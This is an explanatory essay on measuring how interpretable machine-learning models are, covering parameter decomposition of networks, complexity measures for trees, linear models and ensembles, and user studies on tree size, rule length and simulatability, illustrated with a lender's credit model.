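Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the fixed number with a penalty. They split each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which computes one weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on in fixed proportions. For each input, a small auxiliary network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.95 can shrink by at most 5%, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. The penalty is proportional to the sum of gᵖ over the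 subcomponents, where p is a positive number the user sets, so training gives as many subcomponents as it can a low importance.

On the network with 100 functions, this method also found one part per function in the first weight matrix. In the second, it found 50 parts that are all active together. The older method had split the second matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen number of active components. If they are right, requiring a small number of active components made the older method find parts that the network did not have.

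Random shrinking can still miss combinations of deletions that change the prediction. In the lender's network, deleting all of unit 2's connections leaves the first applicant's score at 1.1. Deleting only the unit's income weight raises its sum to 3, which turns the unit on and lowers the score to 2.5 − 6 − 1.4 = −4.9, or "default". That weight is needed to keep the unit off, so allowing for every combination of deletions raises the count from six to seven.

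In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for the most damaging combinations and trained against them. They decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. The decomposition has 9,972 subcomponents but uses an average of only 205 (2.1%) at each token.

Given the sizes of the model's matrices, each of the 205 subcomponents contains either 1,536 or 3,840 parameters, so together they contain between 315,000 and 787,000. The count of 205 excludes the auxiliary network that selects the subcomponents, much as the count of six effective weights excludes the arithmetic that shows unit 2 is off.

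The selected subcomponents don't fully reproduce the model either. Using only those with an importance above zero raised the prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition was somewhat robust to 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, but failed completely by 160 steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues also faced the problem of units that affects decision complexity when they compared their method with transcoders, which replace a network's layers with simpler functions. A subcomponent and a part of a transcoder differ in size, so they counted active parts in three ways, including the total number of active parameters. Their method needed fewer parts for the same accuracy on all three counts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same objectives.

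In a post announcing the work, they call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, are more cautious, because decomposing a large model takes vast computing power. In their version, they look only for the components that process chosen inputs and put everything else into one large component. They used it to extract a part of a small transformer that handles only CSS, the language for styling web pages.

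### Whether the parts make sense

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights can be explained. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a good rule, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. They repeated the test on ten new samples of text.

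| Model | Weights set to zero in training | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a standard dense model | none | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The percentages are probably too low, since the rules could describe only nearby tokens and not, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a reliable rule is only a partial explanation, because it describes when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. A loan officer who knew that a weight matters for applicants with high debt would still not know why the network needs that weight.

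The subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found in 2026 are often understandable too. One responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but". A language model could pick out the example that did not belong about as well with subcomponents as with parts of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored low importance values. Parts that are used often can also be understandable. Two subcomponents that make the network attend to recent tokens are active on more than 96% of all tokens, and the researchers could explain what both do.

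Fewer weights therefore made the parts of these networks easier to explain, but most parts were still not understandable. Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule. For the clearest successes, such as the bracket circuit, counting weights also could not replace a researcher's work to interpret the circuit or an experiment to check the interpretation.

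## Measuring interpretability by the shape of the function or the difficulty of explaining it

All the measures discussed so far count the parts of a model, an explanation or a circuit. Researchers have also compared models of different classes without counting parts. Some measure the shape of the function a model computes, meaning how its output varies with its inputs. Others ask how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model's decisions.

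### Main effects and interactions

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, split a model's output into three pieces:

output = average output + main effects + interactions

A main effect is a curve that shows how the output changes, on average, as one feature changes. Interactions are whatever these curves leave unexplained because the effect of one feature depends on another.

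To draw the curve for debt, a program sorts applicants into groups with similar debts. For each group, it moves every applicant's debt from the bottom of the group's range to the top, keeps the other features the same, and averages the changes in output. The curve is the running total of these averages from the lowest group to the highest.

Molnar and colleagues derive three numbers from the split:

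- Features used is the number of features that affect the output. A program replaces one feature's values in a sample of cases with values from other cases, and counts the feature if any prediction changes.
- Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the output that the main effects fail to explain. It is 0 if they reproduce the output exactly.
- Main effect complexity is the average number of coefficients it takes to approximate the curves with straight segments. A straight line counts as 1, and so does a single step between two flat levels. Two sloping segments count as 3. Features with more influence on the output get more weight in the average.

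Suppose a lender's tree outputs 1 ("repay") for applicants with a high income and low debt, and 0 ("default") for everyone else. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average output is 0.25. Raising income from low to high increases the output by 1 if debt is low and by 0 if debt is high, an average of 0.5. The main effect of income is therefore +0.25 for a high income and −0.25 for a low one. The main effect of debt is likewise +0.25 for low debt and −0.25 for high debt.

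| Applicant | Tree's output | Average plus main effects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| High income, high debt | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Low income, low debt | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Low income, high debt | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.25. The squared differences between the tree's output and its average add up to 0.75, so the interaction strength is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. The tree has only five nodes, but a third of the variation in its output comes from an interaction.

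### Seven models compared

Molnar and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on each of four datasets. One dataset has 81 features for each of 2,000 superconducting materials, and the task is to predict the temperature at which each one becomes superconducting.

| Model (superconductivity) | Features used | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
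| Decision tree, depth 2 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 417.6 |
| Decision tree | 8 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 325.0 |
| Boosted additive model | 14 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 360.3 |
| Linear model with penalty | 50 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 351.1 |
| Linear model | 81 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 337.4 |
| Support vector machine | 81 | 0.25 | 2.2 | 256.0 |
| Random forest | 81 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 167.4 |

A depth-2 tree that uses three features must be a full tree, so its decision complexity is 7, compared with 81 for the ordinary linear model. Interaction strength ranks the two in the opposite order, with the small tree at 0.22, almost as high as the forest, and the linear model at zero.

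For someone who reads the tree itself, 7 is the better guide. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't account for a model's structure and can be high for short trees. Interaction strength is more useful to someone who can't read the model and relies on a plot of each feature's average effect. If a larger loan raises the output for some applicants and lowers it for others, the average curve may be flat even though loan size affects the output for every applicant. When interaction strength is near zero, these plots are safe to use. For example, on a bike rental dataset, the random forest scored only 0.06, so nine curves would summarise its output fairly well, however many nodes it has.

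A model can also have many parameters and compute a simple function. Molnar and colleagues searched for good trade-offs between accuracy and their three measures when predicting the quality of 4,870 white wines. One model they found, a support vector machine with a very wide kernel, used all 11 features but had an interaction strength of 0 and a main effect complexity of 1, so its output was close to that of a linear model with 11 coefficients. Jo and colleagues' rule for nonlinear kernels would still count every support vector. The most accurate model, with 269 boosted trees, had an interaction strength of 0.64. Its predictions were off by 0.41 points on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.58 for the support vector machine.

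Measures based only on the function give the same result for predictively equivalent trees, whatever their sizes, but the result depends on which output the researcher chooses. Suppose the lender replaces the five-node tree with a logistic regression whose score adds 4 for a high income and 4 for low debt, then subtracts 6. Only applicants with both get a positive score, so the regression makes the same decisions as the tree. Its interaction strength is 0 for the score, 0.21 for the probability of repaying and 0.33 for the final decision. A researcher will therefore make a regression look simpler by comparing its score, rather than its decision, with a tree's decision.

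The estimates are also slightly imprecise. On a dataset about abalone, a type of shellfish, the depth-2 tree used only one feature, so its interaction strength should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.02. More broadly, interaction strength combines interactions between pairs of features with those among larger groups. The method in *midr* (2025) can separate them. It chooses the main effects, or the main effects and pairs, that leave the smallest possible share of the variation unexplained.

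### How independently a model can fit different cases

In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) measure how far a model can change its prediction for one case without changing its prediction for another. They call this feature-similarity complexity.

For a model with adjustable parameters, the measure uses gradients. The gradient for an applicant lists how much the prediction would change with a small change in each parameter. If two applicants' gradients point in the same direction, any small adjustment that changes one prediction also changes the other. If the gradients are at right angles, training can adjust one prediction and leave the other alone. The measure averages over pairs of cases:

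complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle between the two gradients)

It ranges from 0, when all the gradients are parallel, to 1, when they are all at right angles.

Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers have no gradients of this kind, so Allerbo and Schön substitute a simpler test of similarity. Two cases in a tree have a similarity of 1 if they share a leaf and 0 if they don't. For nearest neighbours, the similarity is 1 if one case is among the other's k neighbours. With n training cases, and counting each case as its own first neighbour, this gives:

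complexity = 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1)

The lender's five past applicants show how this differs from counting training points. In the lender's original tree, A and E share a leaf, B and D share another, and C is alone. Two of the ten pairs therefore share a leaf, so the complexity is 0.8.

| Model, with five past applicants | Decision complexity | Feature-similarity complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nearest neighbour | 5 | 1.0 |
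| 3 nearest neighbours | 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 nearest neighbours | 5 | 0.0 |
| Five-node tree | 5 | 0.8 |

With five neighbours, every new applicant gets the same prediction, because the vote always includes the whole file. The new measure reflects this, unlike decision complexity.

Allerbo and Schön prove that a tree's complexity rises with every split, from 0 for a single leaf to 1 when each training case has its own leaf. How much it rises depends on how the split divides the cases. For 100 applicants, a three-node tree that splits them 50–50 scores 0.51, while a 21-node tree that separates ten applicants one at a time and leaves the other 90 together scores only 0.19. Counting nodes would instead rank the 21-node tree as more complex.

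For forests, the measure rises with the number of trees but levels off. When the model averages B similar trees, the increase over a single tree is proportional to 1 − 1/B, so 100 trees give 99% of the possible increase. Doubling the forest to 200 trees doubles its decision complexity but raises the share only to 99.5%.

Allerbo and Schön distinguish the complexity of a model from that of the function it learns. A flexible model can learn a simple function, for example if training sets all its parameters to zero. Their measure describes the model's complexity. In a linear regression, an applicant's gradient consists of the applicant's feature values, plus a 1 for the intercept, whatever the coefficients are, so feature-similarity complexity stays the same if the lasso sets 15 of 20 coefficients to zero, even though the regression becomes much easier to read.

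In a neural network, the gradients change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average the complexity over all the training steps, giving more weight to steps that reduce the error more. Calculating their measure therefore requires information from training, whereas decision complexity requires only the finished network. In their experiments with images, adding hidden units to a network eventually reduced its complexity by their measure, even though each unit added parameters. They suggest that large networks can adapt to the data more easily without using a more complex model than necessary.

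The measure is best suited to assessing how flexibly a model can fit data, which affects how well it will predict new cases. It is a poor guide to what people can follow. For example, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier gets the highest possible score, but a loan officer can explain its prediction by pointing to a single past applicant.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

The second approach starts from questions that people ask about decisions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* considers classifiers with yes-or-no features and defines three main questions, called queries:

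- Minimum change required: can changing at most k of this applicant's features flip the prediction?
- Minimum sufficient reason: does the applicant have a sufficient reason with at most k features?
- Counting completions: given the values of some features, how many ways of filling in the others lead to a "yes"?

A related query is whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason. The paper calls one class of models more interpretable than another for a given query if the query is in an easier complexity class for the first than for the second.

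| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For the other problems, no known method is fast in every case. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are the easiest of these. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder, and #P-complete counting problems harder still. The decision diagrams here are like trees, except that branches can merge. No path through them tests the same feature twice. The networks use ReLU units.

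A points system shows why most of these questions are easy for linear models. Suppose the lender gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for low debt, 2 for a high income and 1 for no late payments, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant who meets all four criteria has 11 points. A program can find the smallest change that leads to a refusal by removing the criteria worth the most points first. Losing the job leaves 6 points, which is still enough, but losing the low debt as well leaves 3, so the smallest change is two criteria. Adding criteria in the same order gives the shortest sufficient reason. A steady job and low debt are worth 8 points, which guarantees approval, while no single criterion is enough.

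Counting completions has no such shortcut. Eight of the 16 possible combinations reach 6 points, but with n criteria there are 2ⁿ combinations. If the points are small whole numbers, a computer can instead add one criterion at a time and tally how many combinations reach each total, of which there are only 12 here. This makes counting easier for scoring systems than for regressions whose coefficients have many decimal places.

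Counting is easy for a tree because each input reaches exactly one leaf, so a program can add up the inputs that reach each "yes" leaf. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree, because there may be many ways to rule out every path to the opposite prediction.

These results support the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, although linear models have no advantage in counting completions. They don't settle whether trees or linear models are more interpretable, since each does better on one query. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption and with limits on the precision of the weights, that finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Counting connections can give the opposite order. With 20 features, a 36-layer network with 20 units in each hidden layer has 14,020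 connections, while a 6-layer network with 100 units in each hidden layer has 42,100.

Because the ratings apply to whole classes, a tree with five nodes gets the same rating as one with 5,101. They also describe the worst case as models grow. The lender's network has only three yes-or-no inputs, so a computer could answer any of these queries by trying all eight combinations.

### Ensembles with few or small members

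*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. It adds a query about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by how much each contributes. In the table, "hard" covers every category above except "fast".

| Query | One tree | Fixed number of trees | One linear model | Two linear models | Any number of small trees or linear models |
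|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Minimum change required | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Fast | Hard | Hard |
| Counting completions | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley values | Fast | Fast | Hard | Hard | Hard |

All five queries remain hard for ensembles whose members have a fixed maximum size, as long as the number of members can grow. Limiting the number of members makes every query easier for trees except the minimum sufficient reason, which is already hard for one tree. It doesn't help with linear models, because two are enough to make every query hard. For the minimum sufficient reason, Bassan and colleagues prove the higher level of difficulty, Σ₂ᵖ, with five linear models.

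The proof for two linear models relies on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target and is NP-complete. Suppose both models add up the same points for warning signs. The first predicts "repay" if the total is below 37, the second predicts "repay" if it is above 37, and the lender grants a loan if either model predicts "repay". The lender then refuses only applicants with exactly 37 points. If the four possible signs are worth 7, 11, 18 and 26 points, an applicant with the second and fourth signs is refused. Finding out whether anyone could be refused therefore requires solving a subset-sum problem.

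A lender would have no good reason to build such a pair, and the problem is hard only when the points have many digits. If the points are small whole numbers, a computer could again list the possible totals. The result rules out a method that is fast for every pair of linear models, but many real pairs may be easy to explain.

Trees are different because a program can merge a few of them into one by attaching copies of one tree to the leaves of another, as Bressan and colleagues did in their proof. Merging k trees with m leaves each gives a tree with at most mᵏ leaves. The average tree in Jo and colleagues' COMPAS forest has about 296 leaves, so merging three such trees would give at most about 26 million leaves, which a computer can handle. The limit for all 100 trees is far too large.

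This leads to a clear disagreement with decision complexity. Three trees of 591 nodes have 1,773 nodes in total, while 100 trees of five nodes have only 500. But combining the 100 small trees into one could produce a tree with up to 3¹⁰⁰ leaves, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when explanations matter. Their advice suits a bank that has to tell every refused applicant the smallest change that would have led to a loan. A loan officer who had to read either forest unaided would find it hard, though they could read any one of the small trees.

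### Rules that are easy to read but hard to explain

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, studied trees, decision lists and decision sets in more detail. They confirm that small trees are hard to explain when they vote together, even if no tree has more than five nodes, the size of the lender's original tree. They also find that lists and sets of rules are harder to explain than trees. For a single tree, a computer can quickly find the smallest change that flips a prediction, or a sufficient reason with no unnecessary features. Finding either is hard for a single list or set of rules, and finding such a reason is hard even if no rule has more than three conditions.

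The reason is that rules can overlap. Suppose every rule in a set predicts "repay", and applicants who meet none of them are predicted to default. To find out whether the lender would refuse anyone, a computer has to check whether the rules together cover every possible applicant. In a tree without contradictory paths, it only has to look for a "default" leaf.

Some questions about rules are still manageable. Ordyniak and colleagues give a method for finding a change to at most k features. Its running time grows with aᵏ times the square of the list's size, where a is the largest number of conditions in a rule. With three conditions per rule and k = 2, aᵏ is only 9.

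Their comparison between trees and rules also needs care, because a method counts as "fast" relative to the size of the model. Suppose the lender approves anyone who meets at least one of 20 rules, each with two conditions that appear in no other rule. The list has 40 conditions, but any tree that makes the same decisions needs more than a million leaves. A fast method could therefore take longer on the tree than a slow method takes on the list. Decision complexity counts the nodes, so it would at least show how much larger the tree is.

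Ordyniak and colleagues caution against drawing immediate practical conclusions from such results. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that research on the smallest input changes that alter a prediction, and on similar explanations, has focused on linear models, ReLU networks and decision diagrams. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), many explanations with formal guarantees are hard to compute, typically more so for complex or highly nonlinear models.

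## What studies with people show about size and understanding

Jo and colleagues published decision complexity without testing it on people, so the evidence on whether a lower count helps anyone comes from studies of other measures. In most of these studies, people worked through a small model by hand, answered questions about it, or judged how convincing it was.

### Counting the operations in one prediction

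Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, came closest to testing the comparison made with decision complexity. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. They analysed the answers of the 930 who said they had done their best and who got a simple addition question right.

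The researchers invented the data so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each dataset had two, four or eight features, all whole numbers labelled with letters. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in worksheets that told them what to multiply and add, and how to use Google to calculate the logistic function at the end.

Each participant first worked out the model's answer for one input, which tests simulatability. They then worked out its answer after a small change to one feature, which the researchers call a "what if" question. A participant who guessed would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

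| Model | Simulation correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with trees than with the other models on both questions. On simulation, the difference between regressions and networks was not statistically significant, perhaps because their worksheets were so similar. On the "what if" question, people did better with regressions than with networks, and their answers for networks were not statistically better than guesses.

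Decision complexity would not have predicted the trees' lead over regressions. The paper shows a two-feature tree that puts one input through ten tests, so the tree has at least 21 nodes. A regression on the same two features has a decision complexity of 2. But part of the trees' lead may come from the simplest dataset, where a single test was enough to classify every case.

Friedler and colleagues proposed a different measure, the runtime operation count, which is the number of arithmetic and Boolean steps a model executes on one input. To calculate it, they rewrote scikit-learn's prediction code in plain Python and recorded each of these steps as the code ran. At each test in a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and chooses a branch. They count the lookup as arithmetic, so each test adds three operations.

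In the tree with two features, an input that reaches its leaf after five tests requires 17 operations (6 arithmetic and 11 Boolean), and one that goes through ten tests requires 32 (11 arithmetic and 21 Boolean). Both totals equal three operations per test plus two at the leaf. The runtime operation count therefore varies by prediction, and for trees it ranks inputs by path length. Decision complexity gives both inputs the same score because they use the same tree.

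People took longer as the operation count rose, most clearly on the simulation question. For trees, accuracy also fell as the count rose. Accuracy didn't clearly fall for regressions or networks, but they covered narrower ranges of operations, which may have hidden a trend. Their ranges also didn't overlap, so the study can't show whether networks were harder because they took more operations or for some other reason.

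The researchers suggest that the count could be used to assess other kinds of model without a user study. Their results don't yet justify this, since the count did not clearly predict accuracy for two of the three kinds they tested.

### Path length and tree size

Long paths occur only in trees with many nodes, so a study that compares short and long paths in different trees may partly be measuring the effect of tree size.

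Some evidence suggests that people find larger models harder to use. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, asked people to solve problems using models in several formats. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, report that participants were less accurate, slower and less confident with larger models. Format also mattered, and people were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions next to their outcomes.

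In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) distinguished the effect of path length from that of tree size. They wrote 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as birds and fish. The respondents were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students. All 69 answered the first set of questions, and 52 finished the survey.

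The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. The researchers also varied question depth, their term for the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question. When the question is how to classify a single animal, this is the number of tests on the animal's path. Respondents answered questions of different depths about trees with the same number of leaves and branches per test, so the researchers could measure the effect of depth by itself.

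Question depth was the most important property tested. When people classified animals, each extra level of depth made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the deeper question as significantly harder in 16 of 18. Depth did not affect accuracy, but almost 98% of the answers were right, which left little room for a difference. In the harder tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, but the drop was not statistically significant.

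The number of leaves had a weaker effect. More leaves made questions slower and harder to answer, except when a leaf near the top of the tree was enough to answer them.

Two studies with different participants and data found that people take longer to follow a decision through a tree when the path is longer. This is fairly good evidence for per-prediction counts for this task. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, since only the study by Friedler and colleagues found a clear decline. Neither study can show whether path length or the operation count is the better measure, because the two rise together in a tree.

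The case against whole-model counts is limited to small trees. A tree with 11 leaves and two-way tests has 21 nodes, so the survey covers trees about as large as the full trees that Jo and colleagues counted. It provides little evidence about their much larger CART trees. A person may struggle even to find the right path in a diagram that fills several pages.

Piltaver and colleagues used their results to propose two new measures for trees. One is a weighted sum of leaf depths, which is similar to average path length.

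### New concepts, longer rules and repeated terms

Counting nodes or conditions gives each one the same weight. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether some additions to a model slow people down more than others.

The experiments used decision sets whose rules described the food that imaginary aliens liked or the medicine they needed, so participants could not rely on what they knew about people. In each version, one experiment varied the length of the rules, another varied the number of new concepts, and a third varied how often the relevant terms appeared. Participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one fact would make a suggestion right or wrong.

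A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules may use. For example, a lender could define "stretched" as having high debt and at least one late payment, and then write rules about stretched applicants. The table shows how much longer people took for each addition, counting only correct answers.

| Addition | Medicine version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
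| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more term in the rules' outputs | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more appearance of the relevant terms | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

A new concept therefore slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines. Over the full range they tested, Lage and colleagues estimated that new concepts added around 20 seconds, length around 10 and repeated terms a few seconds at most.

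The effect of new concepts was statistically clear in both versions, the effect of length in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither. The ranking of length above repetition also depends on how much of each the researchers added. They increased the number of lines from two to ten, but the number of times a term appeared only from two to five. Each extra appearance of a term did not add noticeably less time than each extra line.

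People also took longer when the rules named a concept and defined it separately than when they wrote out its conditions wherever they applied. The difference was 13 seconds in the medicine version and 8 seconds in the food version. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. A lender that reduces the number of conditions in its rules by defining "stretched" once might therefore make them slower to use.

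None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking more time.

These results suggest that a useful count would give some parts of a model more weight than others. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues penalised harder features more heavily in their clock-drawing test, but they chose the penalties by judgment. Times like those in the table could be used to set such weights instead, at least for small sets of rules.

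### Simpler models and missed mistakes

Someone who can reproduce a model's calculation may still not notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression.

The regression used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its features and predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

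For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. The two regressions have decision complexities of 2 and 8, so this supports using parameter counts to compare models of the same class. The result doesn't show whether to count the parameters in the whole model or only those needed for one prediction, because the two counts are the same for a regression.

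People were worse at predicting the output of the larger, eight-feature model when they could see its coefficients than when it was presented as a black box. Hiding the coefficients does not change a model's decision complexity, so this measure can't reflect the effect.

The simple, visible model also did not improve people's decisions. Participants followed its predictions no more closely than those of the eight-feature black box, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate on average.

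One of the last apartments was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the unusual combination, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the coefficients then corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between visible and hidden models.

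The number of features may also matter less when people judge a model's quality. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) asked people to pick the more accurate of two black-box models from explanations of their predictions. It found no evidence that the number of features in the explanation affected how well they did.

### When longer rules seem more plausible

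People sometimes prefer the longer of two rules. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed online workers 158 pairs of rules. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one that applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The longer one was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

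The workers gave 1,002 judgments of which rule was more plausible. The researchers measured the link between length and plausibility with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no link. Tau was 0.37 in the dataset on mushrooms and 0.20 in the one on quality of life in cities, so people tended to prefer longer rules there. In the other two datasets, on traffic accidents and films, length made no significant difference.

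Part of the preference for longer rules may come from misreading "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually means everyone in either group, whereas a rule with "and" covers only people who are in both. The researchers repeated the task with workers who had passed test questions about this. The preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, where tau was 0.28.

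Fürnkranz and colleagues also review earlier studies in which people's knowledge of the subject affected how they judged models. Allahyari and Lavesson found that students considered larger models more comprehensible on a labour dataset, a subject they were expected to know well, but preferred smaller models for contact lenses, which they knew less about. Kononenko found that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a model that showed a weight for every attribute.

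This evidence concerns what people accept or say they understand, so it doesn't contradict the finding that longer paths take more time to follow. A loan officer could find a rule with five conditions more convincing than a rule with one and still make more mistakes applying the longer rule. But the evidence weakens the case for treating a low count as a sign that experts will want to use a model.

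### User studies in 2026

Recent studies have looked at other properties alongside size. *Clarity*, by Panousis and Marcos (2026), concerns image classifiers that first detect named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use them to choose a class. Its measure combines how few concepts the model uses for an image, how many of those concepts are really present, and how accurate the classification is. In a study with people, this combination matched participants' trust better than any of the three alone. A model can use few concepts and still use the wrong ones, which a count would not reveal.

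*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compared two ways of showing how the hour of the day affects bike rentals: separate curves for different conditions, such as working days and days off, and a single curve plus heatmaps for pairs of features. The 25 participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with the separate curves and 34% with the heatmaps. Among the 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning, the gap was wider, at 65% against 31%.

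The study is small, and the researchers did not balance the order in which people saw the two displays, so practice may explain some of the difference. The displays also differed in form and number of plots. Even so, experts had as much trouble with heatmaps as everyone else.

*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) studied solutions to combinatorial problems rather than classifiers. In its exploratory study, 73 people made 1,664 judgments, and the solutions' complexity was significantly linked to which ones people found more interpretable. None of these three studies tested whether a classifier's parameter count predicts what people can do with it.

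### From small exercises to real audits

Most of these experiments used models that a person could work through in a few minutes. An auditor checking a lender's model, however, needs to know whether it would treat any applicant unreasonably, and she can use what she knows about lending to recognise a suspicious rule. Researchers used the invented numbers and aliens to keep such knowledge out, which made the experiments better controlled but less like an audit.

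The participants may also differ from auditors. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but kept only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions, so their results describe people who were already fairly comfortable with logical rules.

Experience seems to matter more when the task is more like an audit. In one task, Piltaver and colleagues asked people to compare branches of a tree to find a property that was unusual for a class, such as a bird that can't fly. Data-mining experts got 89% of these questions right and students got 64%. When the task was only to classify an animal, experts got 99% right and students did nearly as well. A study that tested only students on simple classification would have missed most of this difference.

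The apartment experiments are the strongest evidence against treating simulation as a substitute for auditing, because the participants who could best predict the model's output were no better at catching its worst mistake. But the participants were members of the public, and a professional valuer might have immediately noticed the three bathrooms.

For audits, the evidence does not clearly favour any count. A whole-model count is reasonable because an auditor has to compare many branches, but this reasoning comes from the task, not from an experiment. Researchers could test it by planting a fault, such as a branch that refuses applicants after a pay rise, in trees of 15 and 779 nodes and recording how many loan officers find it in each.
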